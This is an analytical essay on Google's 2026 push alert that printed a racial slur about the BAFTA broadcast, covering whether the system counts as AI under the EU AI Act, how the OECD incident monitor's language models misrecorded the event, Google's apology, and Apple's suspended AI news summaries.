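Even if nobody chose the slur, the software did not necessarily infer it. A lookup table could return a word for "the V-word" that was not in the input and that nobody approved for that alert. The table would infer nothing, because someone had already decided which word it would return. On the Commission's reading, whether a system counts as AI depends on how engineers built it, which nobody can tell from a screenshot of its output.

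A defender of the argument can reply that the software also had to pick the slur as the topic of articles that mentioned many other things, which a table of euphemisms can't do. But a program that counts words could do this, and such a program is probably not AI under the Act.

The system probably does count as AI. Google has described software that analyses web content for topics and looks for patterns among them, and it would be surprising if a company with its expertise had built this in 2026 without any machine learning. This is a judgement about how Google works, and the definitions of AI add little to it.

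Even if the conclusion is true, it does not show that Google lied. A critic would also have to show that the learned part caused the error. In the entity-linking design, the linker correctly identifies what "the V-word" refers to, and the mistake comes only when other code prints the entry's name. A critic could fairly respond that choosing an insult as the story's main topic was already a mistake, possibly made by a learned ranking program. Google has not published enough to settle which part was at fault.

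### Green's argument that the distinction is meaningless

Green, in *The Guardrail Crisis*, argues that it hardly matters whether the alert came from AI. Green, an independent technology writer, says that Google is not necessarily lying, but that the line it draws between AI and other automation has become "functionally meaningless" for the public. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A slur on a lock screen does the same harm whether a language model or a keyword matcher produced it.
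2. In both cases, no person read the line before the system sent it.
3. The harm and the lack of human review are what should determine how we judge and regulate such a system.
4. Therefore, the distinction is meaningless in practice, and regulators should abandon it.

It is hard to dispute that the alert does the same harm whether or not the system counts as AI, because the recipient sees the same word. It is also safe to infer that no person reviewed the alert before it was sent, since Google mentioned only automatic systems and filters, and almost anyone who had read the line would have stopped it.

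The third premise fails, at least in part. Harm and lack of review show that something went badly wrong, but not how to prevent it from happening again, because the right fix depends on the cause.

If the system uses a lookup table, an engineer can delete a row or stop the program from printing text from that column, then read the table to confirm that no other slur can appear in an alert. Retraining a learned linker would not help if it had linked the euphemism correctly, so the sensible repair is to keep the entry for searches and block it from alerts.

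A developer can't fix a language model by deleting or marking a single entry. It can change the model's instructions or training and then test the model on many articles, but the tests give only an estimate of how often slurs will still appear. If the model writes 10,000 trial alerts and none contains a slur, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate at anywhere up to about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A service that sent a million different alerts a month could expect up to about 300 with slurs, so the developer would still need a separate check on the output. A regulator could not tell whether a promised repair made sense without knowing which kind of system Google used.

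Green answers this well. A check on the finished line, by a person or a word list, would have caught the slur in all four systems, and Google's duty to have such a check does not depend on whether the software was AI. His argument supports a rule covering all automatic publishing, but not the stronger claim that the distinction between AI and other software has no use, because investigators need it once a check has failed.

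Green also overstates how closely the alert resembles language models' errors. He writes that the system "failed in precisely the same way" as an AI summariser would have done, and compares it with Apple's news summaries, one of which falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murder, had shot himself. Apple's summary was fluent but false, whereas the BAFTA alert made no false claim about anyone and was wrong because it included a slur. A list of banned words would have blocked the slur but not the Mangione summary, while a check of claims against the source article might have blocked only the summary.

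Green cites the OECD's incident monitor, whose "analysts", he says, noted AI-like processing regardless of Google's denial. The OECD's entry, *Google AI Push Notification Includes Racial Slur, Prompts Apology* (2026), states that an AI system was involved in generating the alert. But the OECD explains that language models classify the monitor's events from news reports, so the entry is not evidence of how Google's software works.

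If Google's denial is true, people can learn almost nothing about language models from the alert, and it does not belong among the failures of chatbots. A language model might well have avoided the slur, since developers train these models not to produce such words unprompted, but the alert is not evidence of that either. For someone deciding whether to let a language model write news alerts, the case shows only that the older kind of automation can fail badly too.

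### What turns on the answer in law

Green worries that the definition could become a "regulatory escape hatch" for companies that say their software isn't AI. Such companies could avoid only the rules that apply to AI systems, and the European Commission says that the AI Act places no requirements on the vast majority of those systems.

The duty most relevant to a news alert is in Article 50(4). Deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, must disclose when they have used it to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the disclosure must be clear to readers without special tools, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever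 is higher.

None of this applied to the BAFTA alert, because the duty began on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm, and companies do not have to label text they published earlier. The 2026 amendments did not postpone this duty. They gave generative systems already on the market before August extra time, until 2 December 2026, only for a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on generated content.

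The disclosure duty would probably not apply to an identical alert today either, even if Google conceded that AI had produced it. The subject would qualify, because the Commission includes cultural developments that may be publicly debated. An alert sent to hundreds or thousands of strangers would probably count as published. But the Commission says that short texts do not inform the public if they do not materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, and "See more on" followed by one word conveys almost no information. The informative part of the alert was the headline, which came from The Hollywood Reporter. The duty would be more likely to apply if a language model had written a whole sentence about the ceremony. The Commission's examples of text that needs a label include an AI-generated storm warning on a weather institute's social media profile.

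The marking duty would not help either. It applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed, and the European Commission excludes single words, captions and interface labels from it.

Article 50(4) has an exception for text that has gone through human review or editorial control, provided that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge, examine the substance and check the facts. A spelling check or an automated review is not enough, so Google's safety filters would not have qualified even if they had worked. Google also could not have relied on The Hollywood Reporter's editors, because the exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after editors approve the text.

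This exception is more relevant to the February error than the disclosure duty itself. A disclosure would have told recipients that AI had produced the line, but they would still have received the slur. A company that wants to avoid the label has a reason to have someone read its alerts before they go out, and that person would have caught the slur.

Green is therefore right that a company could avoid rules by arguing that its system isn't AI, but in this case Google would have had almost no rules to avoid. His concern is stronger for more demanding rules, such as those for high-risk systems, where a company could save a great deal of work by persuading a regulator that its software only follows rules written by people. Lawmakers can avoid the problem by basing a rule on what a system does. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, already does this. Its provision on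 labelling realistic fake images, audio and video applies whether or not they were made with AI.

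## How the alert came to be recorded as an AI incident

The claim that AI wrote the alert came from Deadline and persisted after Deadline corrected it. Deadline's first report called the alert "AI-generated", according to The Daily Beast. After hearing from Google, Deadline added a clarification that "a tech error" had caused the slur to appear and that "it was not AI-generated". Other outlets copied Deadline's report, though it may not have been the first, since Green's references include an "exclusive" from Black Current News.

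Mediaite still had "AI-generated" in its headline and opening sentence on 25 February, the day after Google's apology. It may have corrected the page since. Engadget, a technology news site, had not corrected its article by 17 August. The article was still headlined *Google sent an AI-generated push alert that included a racial slur* (2026) and still compared the alert to Apple's faulty AI news summaries. Both outlets credit Deadline and quote Google's apology without the denial, so their writers probably worked from Deadline's first version. Anyone who followed Engadget's credit to Deadline after the clarification would have found that Deadline no longer stood by the claim.

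Other outlets carried the denial. TheWrap put it in the first paragraph, but the web address Green gives for that report contains the words "ai-generated", so TheWrap may also have begun with the claim and then changed its text. Futurism and The Daily Beast reported both Deadline's original wording and the clarification.

### The OECD's entry

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which collects news reports automatically, has an entry for the alert, dated 24 February. The summary calls the alert "AI-generated". The explanation below it says the event is listed because an AI system directly harmed communities "by spreading harmful language and causing public outrage". Neither mentions Google's denial.

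The summary also says that Google promised to prevent "similar AI-generated content errors". Google had promised better guardrails for its notifications and had denied that AI was involved, so this wording makes its apology read almost like an admission that AI caused the error. The entry still had this wording on 23 November 2026.

Language models wrote both texts, which are tagged "AI generated". On the same page, the OECD warns against reporting the monitor's information as the official view of the organisation or its member countries, and states that it does not independently verify what the news outlets report. The front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* labels the whole service as a beta version.

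Green attributes the words "indicative of AI-like content processing" to the OECD's analysts, but they appear in neither the summary nor the explanation. They may come from one of the short explanations that AIM attaches to individual articles, like those under OECD's *Google Gemini AI Faces Backlash Over Political and Racial Bias* (2024). If so, a language model read an article containing the denial and still classified the alert as an AI incident.

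### How the monitor works

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day. The OECD describes the steps that follow:

1. Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags it with concepts. AIM takes only events with AI-related tags, such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into AI incidents, AI hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated events.
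3. The models then classify each article separately, this time from its content. If the articles' labels differ, the event takes the most common one.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the entry's title, summary and details, such as the type of harm, from three articles by different outlets. AIM chooses them by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

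AIM adds articles to an event for four days and is likely to treat later coverage as a separate event. The OECD says that about 1,000 events a day go through this process and around 10 are classified as incidents or hazards, although elsewhere on the same page it gives an average of 30 a day.

The first filter might not exclude a corrected story, because an article reporting that an error "did not involve AI" is still partly about AI, and Event Registry could reasonably tag it that way. AIM also writes the summary when it adds the event, so a correction that appears on the third day might be added to the list of articles without changing the entry's text.

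### Two copies against one correction

Suppose three newspapers report the invented harbour festival alert that read "See more on vopper". The Herald reports it first and calls the alert AI-generated. The Gazette and the Courier copy the Herald's story. The company that sent the alert then tells the Herald that no AI was involved. The Herald corrects its article, but the other two papers don't notice.

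The models label the Gazette's and the Courier's articles as AI incidents and the Herald's as unrelated, so the monitor records the event as an AI incident by two votes to one. The Herald was the only paper that spoke to the company, but its article is outvoted by two that repeated the Herald's earlier mistake. If ten papers had copied that mistake, the vote would have been ten to one on the same evidence.

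The event might be included in the monitor even if most of its articles were corrected. The OECD says an event becomes "unrelated" if none of its articles qualifies as an incident or a hazard. This could mean that the vote only decides between "incident" and "hazard", in which case one uncorrected article would be enough to keep the event in the monitor. If "unrelated" can also win the vote, the event would be left out if two of its three articles were corrected.

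The summary could go wrong in the same way. Given all three articles, o3-mini might well include the company's denial. But if the software has already discarded the Herald's article as irrelevant, o3-mini will receive only the two that are wrong.

It is not known which articles the BAFTA entry was based on, or whether Event Registry stored Deadline's report before or after the clarification. The entry's phrase "AI-generated push notification" also appears in Mediaite's headline, but is too common to show where the summary came from.

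### The alert and the definition of an AI incident

The OECD's definition of an AI incident, published in May 2024, requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system lead "directly or indirectly" to a listed kind of harm. An event can meet this definition even if AIM's description of it is wrong.

Google's software probably meets the first condition, although the entry offers no evidence of this beyond the claim that the alert was AI-generated.

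Ordinary use of AI can meet the causal condition, even if the link is indirect, so the condition is easier to meet than the entry's phrase "malfunction or misuse" suggests. Suppose a machine-learned entity linker had correctly identified the slur and ordinary code had then printed it. Google's denial could be true, but the use of AI would still have led indirectly to the slur appearing in the alert, because it would not have appeared without the linker's output.

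But the condition would cover almost anything if read that loosely. If a gas company emails a customer the wrong bill and a learned spam filter correctly lets the message through, the use of the filter also leads indirectly to the harm, and nobody would call that an AI incident. A sensible reading requires the AI to have contributed to what went wrong. A program that made an insult the topic of a news story arguably did, but the case for calling this an AI incident is weaker if the program's learned part only recognised what the euphemism meant.

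The listed harms are:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The alert had nothing to do with infrastructure. AIM tags the event with psychological harm, but distress at reading a word is usually not an injury to health. It also tags "human or fundamental rights" without naming a right that Google violated.

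That leaves harm to communities, for which the definition sets no minimum severity or number of people. The alert probably meets the definition on this ground, because a company with an enormous audience sent out a degrading word for Black people, but this is much less certain than the entry suggests. Public outrage is poor evidence of such harm, since people can be outraged by something that hurt nobody, and many of those angry about the alert had seen only a screenshot.

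### Whether to list disputed events

The main argument for listing events like this one is that the company usually holds all the evidence. If a denial were enough to remove an entry, any company could remove the entries about itself. Companies also volunteer very little information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US financial regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

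The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving certain systems to the authorities, but Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that nobody has to publish those reports. Researchers therefore have to rely on news coverage. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty, including about causes and technical details, is unavoidable. A database limited to proven cases would leave out many real failures.

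On the other hand, listing a disputed claim in an OECD database makes it look like an established fact. Green, for instance, cited the entry to dispute Google's denial, although the entry may rest on the news reports that Google was correcting. A wrong label also misleads engineers who use such entries to study how language models fail.

These are good objections to how AIM worded the entry, but not to listing the event. AIM could answer most of them by adding a sentence that reports Google's denial, and researchers could then decide whether to count disputed cases.

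### Other databases

A simple search found no entry for the alert in the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, two other public collections that might be expected to list it, though the search may have missed one.

People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them. Mengesha and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which "an AI system is implicated". The words "alleged" and "implicated" allow for doubt, while AIM's entry does not. The database's page on the Google Home Mini that read out the N-word, for example, puts "Alleged" before its statement of who developed the system and whom it harmed, and has a link for adding a response.

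The alert would probably qualify as an incident, because several news reports implicated AI in it. An editor who believed Google's account might still have rejected it or looked for a compromise. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, 2022) proposed a second category for the AI Incident Database, called "issues", for reports that don't meet the criteria for incidents but still help people understand where AI could cause harm.

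AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Its scope includes all kinds of automation, so it could list the alert even if Google had used only a lookup table, and Google's denial would matter less there than in the other two collections. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) reports that AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". A slur that forced Google to apologize publicly could count as a small crisis.

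### What the errors do to incident counts

There seems to be no published estimate of how often AIM lists events that did not involve AI. Mengesha and colleagues found that its filters also let through items that are not single incidents, such as trend stories and accounts of possible vulnerabilities. Human editors also misclassify events. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) discusses misclassification in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, notes that three of the incidents it cites may not count as AI incidents under some definitions, and recommends regular audits.

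Before using AIM's data, Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model screen every event that the other two databases did not already cover. The model had to drop any event unless its summary reported actual harm and AI had contributed to that harm. Ordinary IT failures counted only if the summary said that AI was part of how the system worked.

AIM's summary of the BAFTA alert does say so and reports harm, so the entry would very probably have survived screening. Such screening can remove an entry whose summary shows that it doesn't belong, but it can't detect that a summary is wrong. The study had 9,001 incidents after screening and merging duplicates, and 6,129 of them came from AIM. The researchers also compared their model's coding of 100 incidents with a person's and found very close agreement, which is good evidence that the model read the records correctly but not that the records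 were true.

A single mistaken entry barely changes the totals. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper, AIM contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Errors matter more if they become more common. Suppose a monitor lists 1,000 incidents one year, 50 of which did not involve AI, and 1,200 the next, 250 of which did not, because reporters have begun to blame AI for more software faults. The count rises by 20%, while the number of real AI incidents stays at 950.

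Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends instead of totals, because a stable bias affects both years alike. This is sound advice for stable biases, but the habit of calling any automated mistake "AI" may not be stable, since the term became far more common in the news after chatbots arrived.

Incidents are difficult to count even when everyone agrees that AI was involved. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) raises the questions of when an incident begins and ends, and whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. AIM's four-day window unintentionally determines when an incident begins and ends. If a newspaper had published a long article about the BAFTA alert in March, the monitor could have recorded the alert twice.

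Many real incidents never reach a database. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event is most likely to be included when an American chatbot produces something shocking, the output goes viral and the company issues a statement. The BAFTA alert fits this description, except that it did not come from a chatbot. Their example of an event likely to be missed is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem.

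Because so many incidents go unreported, they consider a database a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even if it overcounts some incidents. This is convincing for harms like unfair credit scores, but less so for embarrassing messages from famous companies. Journalists seldom miss those messages and are quick to blame them on AI, so a count of them could easily be too high.

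## Harm, responsibility and the apology

Whether the alert belongs in a database of AI incidents does not change what people saw on their phones. How offensive the slur was depended partly on where it appeared in the alert.

### A slur as the name of a topic

"See more on" normally comes before the ordinary name for a topic, such as "electric cars" or "the Oscars". By using a slur for Black people there, the alert presented it as the normal word for them, which neither Davidson's shout nor the newspaper reports did.

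Davidson's tic did not express an opinion. The organisers had warned the audience about his tics before the ceremony and, according to BAFTA (2026), throughout it. The word was still painful, but the warnings helped people understand that it was involuntary. People who received the alert had no such warning.

Readers can see why a newspaper would mention the slur, because the shout was the news. The topic label had no such reason to include it, since it was only meant to lead readers to more articles, and "BAFTA Film Awards" would have done that.

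The alert probably also did some harm to people with Tourette syndrome. It put the slur directly under a headline about "Tourette's Fallout", as if the word summed up the condition. BAFTA later apologised to people with the condition for the "unfair judgement, stigma, and distress" that the events at the ceremony had caused.

The alert could insult Black recipients even though software has no opinion of them. Many recipients surely guessed that it was a glitch, but they couldn't rule out a hacker or a malicious employee, and it came from a company they had allowed to send them news. Courquet-Lesaulnier quotes the writer Ijeoma Oluo, who says Black people must then work out how to respond, since others call them dangerous if they get angry and conclude that no harm was done if they let it pass. Oluo was writing about Jordan and Lindo, who had an audience of millions. Someone who reads the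 alert alone is spared most of that pressure, unlike someone who opens it in a meeting.

### Intention, numbers and speed

Nobody at Google seems to have meant any harm, which matters a good deal to how much blame the company deserves but less to how much the alert hurt its readers. Some of the pain of reading a slur comes from the word's history, and a reader may feel it before wondering who sent the message. The rest comes from the contempt that slurs usually express, and this may fade once the reader learns that nobody felt any. Recipients could learn that only from the next day's news, if they saw it.

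The activist Brittany Packnett made a stronger claim after the ceremony. Courquet-Lesaulnier reports that Packnett recalled a classmate who had repeatedly threatened her and who, she later learned, had suffered a brain injury. The injury explained his behaviour but did not make her any safer. Her argument is persuasive about threats, because the danger is the same whatever causes it. The comparison is weaker for the alert, which threatened nobody, but it still partly holds because software that prints a slur by accident may do so again until someone repairs it.

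The BBC's complaints unit also separated blame from harm when it ruled on the broadcast in April 2026. It accepted that the BBC had not meant to air the slur but still found a breach of editorial standards, according to RTÉ's *BBC breached editorial standards with BAFTA slur broadcast* (2026).

Google stressed that few users had received the alert. Courquet-Lesaulnier asks whether people should shrug it off if "only 1 million people globally" received it instead of 10 million. Both numbers are hypothetical, and the true number may be far smaller. She is right that the people who received the alert are not comforted by how few they were. But sending a slur to 10 million people would do much more total harm than sending it to a thousand.

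Screenshots make it harder to judge the total harm, because far more people probably saw the alert on social media than on their own lock screens, though usually with someone's criticism attached. Complaints are also a poor measure. Ofcom (2026), the UK's broadcasting regulator, had received 129 complaints about the BBC programme by 2 March, only two of them on the night, but a broadcast of that size must have upset many more people.

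Removing an alert quickly helps only the people who haven't yet seen it. Suppose 1,000 people receive an alert, and 500 look at it within 15 minutes and 900 within two hours. Removing it after 15 minutes would spare 500 people, and after two hours only 100. Google has published no times, so people outside the company can't tell which case is closer. The unedited BBC programme stayed online for more than 12 hours, according to V2 Radio's *BBC investigating 'serious mistake' after racial slur shouted during BAFTAs broadcast* (2026), and the complaints unit found that this had "aggravated the offence".

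Removal also leaves people who did see the alert without an explanation, and they might look again and find it gone. Since Google could delete the alert from those phones, it could presumably have sent them a short apology, but none of the coverage mentions one. An apology would have puzzled recipients who had never noticed the alert, but that seems a minor drawback compared with the benefit of reaching the people Google had offended.

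### Who should answer for the alert

Courquet-Lesaulnier wrote her article for Word In Black, a news collaboration of Black-owned publishers. Her central argument can be set out as follows:

1. Google says that AI did not write the alert.
2. If AI did not write it, automation designed by people produced it.
3. Automation reflects the choices of the people who design and run it.
4. People should answer for what their choices cause.
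5. Therefore, people at Google should answer for the alert.

She also asks who wrote the line and whether Google is firing anyone for it.

The second premise is true but implies too large a difference between AI and other software. People also choose an AI model's training data, instructions and tasks. If a language model had written the alert, someone at Google would have decided to let it write alerts. The conclusion therefore holds even if Google's denial turns out to be wrong, which strengthens Courquet-Lesaulnier's argument. Green similarly argued that the harm did not depend on the label "AI".

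The third premise is true of the system as a whole but not of all the text it produces. People at Google chose to add a topic label to alerts and to send the alerts without anyone reading them first. But probably nobody chose the slur, so it may not have an author.

The best objection is to the fourth premise. We usually blame people only for results they could have foreseen, and the designers of a large system cannot foresee every output. Imagine that three engineers built the software that sent "See more on vopper". Anna wrote the part that links "the V-word" to an entry in the database. Chloe added a filter that checked the finished text. A year later, Ben made the labels tidier by having the software print each entry's preferred name just before sending, after Chloe's filter had run. Each change was sensible, but none of the engineers knew enough about the others' work to see the danger.

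When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to find one who deserves the blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Firing Ben would be unfair, and it would teach his colleagues to hide their mistakes. But the company divided up the work, and only the company could have arranged a test of the whole system. A fair version of Courquet-Lesaulnier's conclusion is that Google must answer as a company, through the managers who decide what it tests before release. Nobody outside Google can say whether an individual also deserves blame without knowing who decided what.

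### What Google could have foreseen

Courts deciding negligence cases generally ask whether a careful person would have expected the kind of harm that occurred, even if not the exact way it happened. Under that test, Google did not have to foresee a shout at an awards ceremony. It plainly expected that its software might produce offensive text, because it had built filters to block such text.

Google had seen similar problems before. The 2015 Maps case had shown that software could pick up slurs from the web and attach them to the wrong things. Later that year, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled a picture of his friend "gorilla". Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied that the company was working on "words to be careful about in photos of people", according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. The alert system needed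 something very similar, a list of words to be careful about in topic labels.

Two former employees later told The New York Times that Google had trained the photo software on too few pictures of Black people. They also said too few employees had tested it before release, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. In 2022 a Google smart speaker read the N-word aloud from a song title that had once been masked. That incident is closer to the alert because a safeguard failed on the same word.

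These cases show that Google had ample warning, but not that the people who built the alert system knew about them. Photos also failed for a different reason, because its software misclassified an image, while the alert system probably interpreted the euphemism correctly. The speaker case and the existence of the filters are therefore better evidence than the longer list of Google's racist failures.

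Courquet-Lesaulnier's list includes a 2020 case whose main facts are accurate. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, tested Google Vision, a service that labels images. Kayser-Bril (2020) reported in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* that the service labelled a thermometer "gun" in a picture of a dark-skinned person and "electronic device" in a similar picture of a light-skinned person. Google apologised and changed the service.

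Courquet-Lesaulnier first calls the photos nearly identical, then describes the second as the same image with lighter skin. Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a test on a single picture of a hand, whose label changed from "gun" to "tool" when the testers lightened the skin. These accounts may well describe two different tests. The test on one picture is better evidence, because two photographs could differ in lighting or angle as well as skin colour.

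Google said that it had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones". That could be true of a biased system. To use invented numbers, a service might mislabel harmless objects as guns in 30 of every 1,000 pictures of dark hands holding them, and in 5 of every 1,000 pictures of light hands. It would make errors for both skin tones, but six times as often for dark hands. A few pictures cannot establish the real rates, and Google did not give them in its reply.

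Courquet-Lesaulnier concludes more broadly from this history that calling racism a system error shows whom the system "was built to protect". She would need evidence that Google protects other groups better to support this conclusion. The Maps case counts slightly against it, because slurs for other groups also brought up places. The best test would be to give the alert system news stories with masked slurs for many groups and see which slurs it spelled out, but only Google could run that test. Still, she is right in her more modest claim that a company that had embarrassed itself with this word before had reason to check for it at the last step.

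### Google's apology

Researchers who study apologies usually break them into parts. A full apology expresses regret, acknowledges who was hurt and how, explains what happened, accepts responsibility, offers some repair and commits to preventing a repeat. Accepting responsibility tends to matter a great deal to recipients. BAFTA's statements make a useful comparison because it apologised for the same word in the same week.

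| Part of the apology | Google | BAFTA |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | "Very sorry" or "deeply sorry" | Apologised "unreservedly" |
| Who was hurt | Called the notification offensive but named no one | Named Jordan and Lindo, and later the Black and disability communities |
| Explanation | A sentence on the substitution and one on the filters | Published the conclusion of an outside review |
| Responsibility | "This mistake" and "our safety filters" | "Full responsibility" |
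| Repair | Removed the alert | Wrote to those directly affected |
| Preventing a repeat | Promised better guardrails | Named three areas of reform |

Google's apology was better than the "sorry if you were offended" kind that Courquet-Lesaulnier expects from companies. Google called the alert a mistake and did not suggest that anyone had misunderstood it. It also gave a partial explanation within a day, which many companies would not have done.

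The acknowledgement was the weakest part of the apology. Google called the notification "offensive", which could also describe one containing a swear word, and none of the quoted sentences mentions Black people or racism. BAFTA's first statement mentioned neither, and it named the Black community only in April. But the day after its ceremony, BAFTA wrote that the language "carries incomparable trauma and pain for so many", so lack of time does not excuse Google for failing to acknowledge the harm. Google had also done better before. In 2020 Tracy Frey, a Google director, told AlgorithmWatch that the connection between the "gun" label and racism was "important to recognize". In 2022 a spokesperson mentioned the pain that the speaker's use of the slur had caused. Reporters may have cut a similar sentence in 2026, but it would be odd if all of them had.

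Google accepts that the fault was its own by writing "our safety filters". But "accidentally applied the offensive term" describes what the systems did and mentions no people, and Courquet-Lesaulnier objects that the phrase makes the slur sound like "corrupted data". Something like "We did not check the final text of our alerts" would have been better, if that was what had gone wrong.

In its apology, Google did not say how many people received the alert, how long it stayed on their phones or what the company would change. It also did not promise a later report, and there is no sign of one in the coverage. Engineers may not have known the full cause on the second day, but long before December that was no longer an excuse for not publishing a report.

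Google could have published a short post like the 2015 one about Maps, which explained where the slurs came from and gave away nothing dangerous. The new post could have said at what step the slur entered the alert, why the filter missed it and whether the software now checks the finished line. Google could reasonably say that an error affecting a very small subset of users does not deserve an investigation like BAFTA's, and it could worry that a detailed report would help people trick its filters, but neither concern rules out a short post.

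Apologies also lose value if the same kind of error keeps happening. When AlgorithmWatch later found that Google Vision had labelled dark-skinned cartoon characters "Mammals", Frey called the result "unacceptable", the same word she had used about the thermometer. Readers who remember the earlier apology have good reason to care more about whether Google fixes the problem than about whether it expresses regret.

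### How the BBC and BAFTA responded

The BBC had to explain itself to more people than Google did. On 25 February, V2 Radio reported that the parliamentary committee for culture, media and sport had asked the BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, what "specific systems" the BBC had for keeping offensive language off the air and why they had failed. On 6 March, the committee published his reply, *Letter from Tim Davie CBE, Director General, BBC, regarding the BBC’s coverage* (Davie, 2026). No comparable body seems to have asked Google anything, so the company could decide how much to disclose.

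The BBC's own complaints unit also investigated and found that the team at the event was unsure whether the slur could be heard on the recording, which delayed the decision to take the programme offline. TheWrap's *BAFTAs N-Word Incident Deemed a ‘Clear Breach’ of BBC Editorial Standards* (2026) reports that the slur the team did cut, directed at the *Sinners* actor Wunmi Mosaku, came within ten minutes of the first. The unit took that cut as evidence of a genuine mistake. The cut is also evidence that the BBC had a sound rule but applied it unreliably, and the same may be true of Google's filters.

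Davidson told Variety that BAFTA had assured guests that "any swearing would be edited out of the broadcast", and that the BBC, which had made documentaries with him, should have "worked harder". RTÉ reports that the BBC's chief content officer wrote letters of apology to Lindo, Jordan and Davidson. But Padgett (2026) reports in *Bafta apologises 'unreservedly' for BBC broadcast racial slur* that Davidson said the BBC had not apologised to him directly. He may have spoken before the letter reached him, or may not have counted it as a direct apology.

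BAFTA hired RISE Associates, a consultancy, to review its part in the events, and published the conclusion on 10 April. The reviewers found that BAFTA had underestimated the risk of a live broadcast appearance, that nobody had escalated early warning signs, and that no one was clearly in charge once things went wrong. They found no evidence of malicious intent. BAFTA accepted the findings and promised to improve how staff share information during ceremonies, how it plans for access and inclusion, and staff knowledge of both.

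The reviewers also rejected the charge of institutional racism, which they defined as bias built into systems so that discriminatory outcomes appear "regardless of individual intent". They blamed planning that had not kept up with BAFTA's goals. They may be right, but BAFTA chose and paid the consultancy, so it was not the ideal judge, and the published conclusion does not set out the evidence. Google's critics could use the same definition, but they would have to show a pattern of unequal results, which a single alert does not establish.

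The most visible result was a change to the seating at the BAFTA Scotland Awards in Glasgow on 15 November. Before the ceremony, McDonald (2026), in *BAFTA Creates Relaxed Space for John Davidson at Scotland Awards*, reported that Davidson would watch by video link from a "separate relaxed space" inside the venue. TMZ's *Tourette's Activist John Davidson to Watch BAFTA Separately After N-Word Outburst* (2026) added that family and friends would join him, that BAFTA had consulted two Tourette charities, and that Davidson had suggested the arrangement himself. *I Swear* won three awards at the ceremony, according to Creamer (2026), in *I Swear leads Bafta Scotland Awards*.

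The arrangement protects other guests from hearing a slur and Davidson from another scandal, but it also keeps the subject of the evening's most nominated film out of the main room. That would be hard to defend if BAFTA had imposed it, but Davidson suggested it himself, which makes it much easier to accept. Even so, after February's backlash he may not have felt entirely free to ask for a seat in the hall.

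### Apple's suspended summaries

Apple's problem in late 2024 was closer to Google's, because it also involved text that software had added to news alerts. Its phones used a language model to condense several notifications into one sentence, and some of the sentences were false. Besides the summary about Luigi Mangione, one turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, into "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024). The summaries appeared to come from the news organisations' apps, so readers could easily blame the BBC for Apple's mistake.

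The BBC complained about Apple's AI-generated news alerts in December 2024. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple promised in January to make the role of AI clearer, then switched the feature off for all news and entertainment apps after critics called this inadequate. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted it to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline.

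Apple brought back its AI summaries of news notifications in a test version of its software in July 2025. Users could choose whether to have summaries for news apps and could report errors, and the summaries appeared in italics with a notice that Apple's AI had written them, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Users also saw a warning in red that summaries might change a headline's meaning, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. The feature returned for the general public that autumn.

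It is uncertain how much the summaries have improved. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported strange results from the test version. After the public release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reported that its writer recalled no errors, compared with about one a week previously. This account relies on one person's memory of one phone, and Apple said little about what it had changed in the model.

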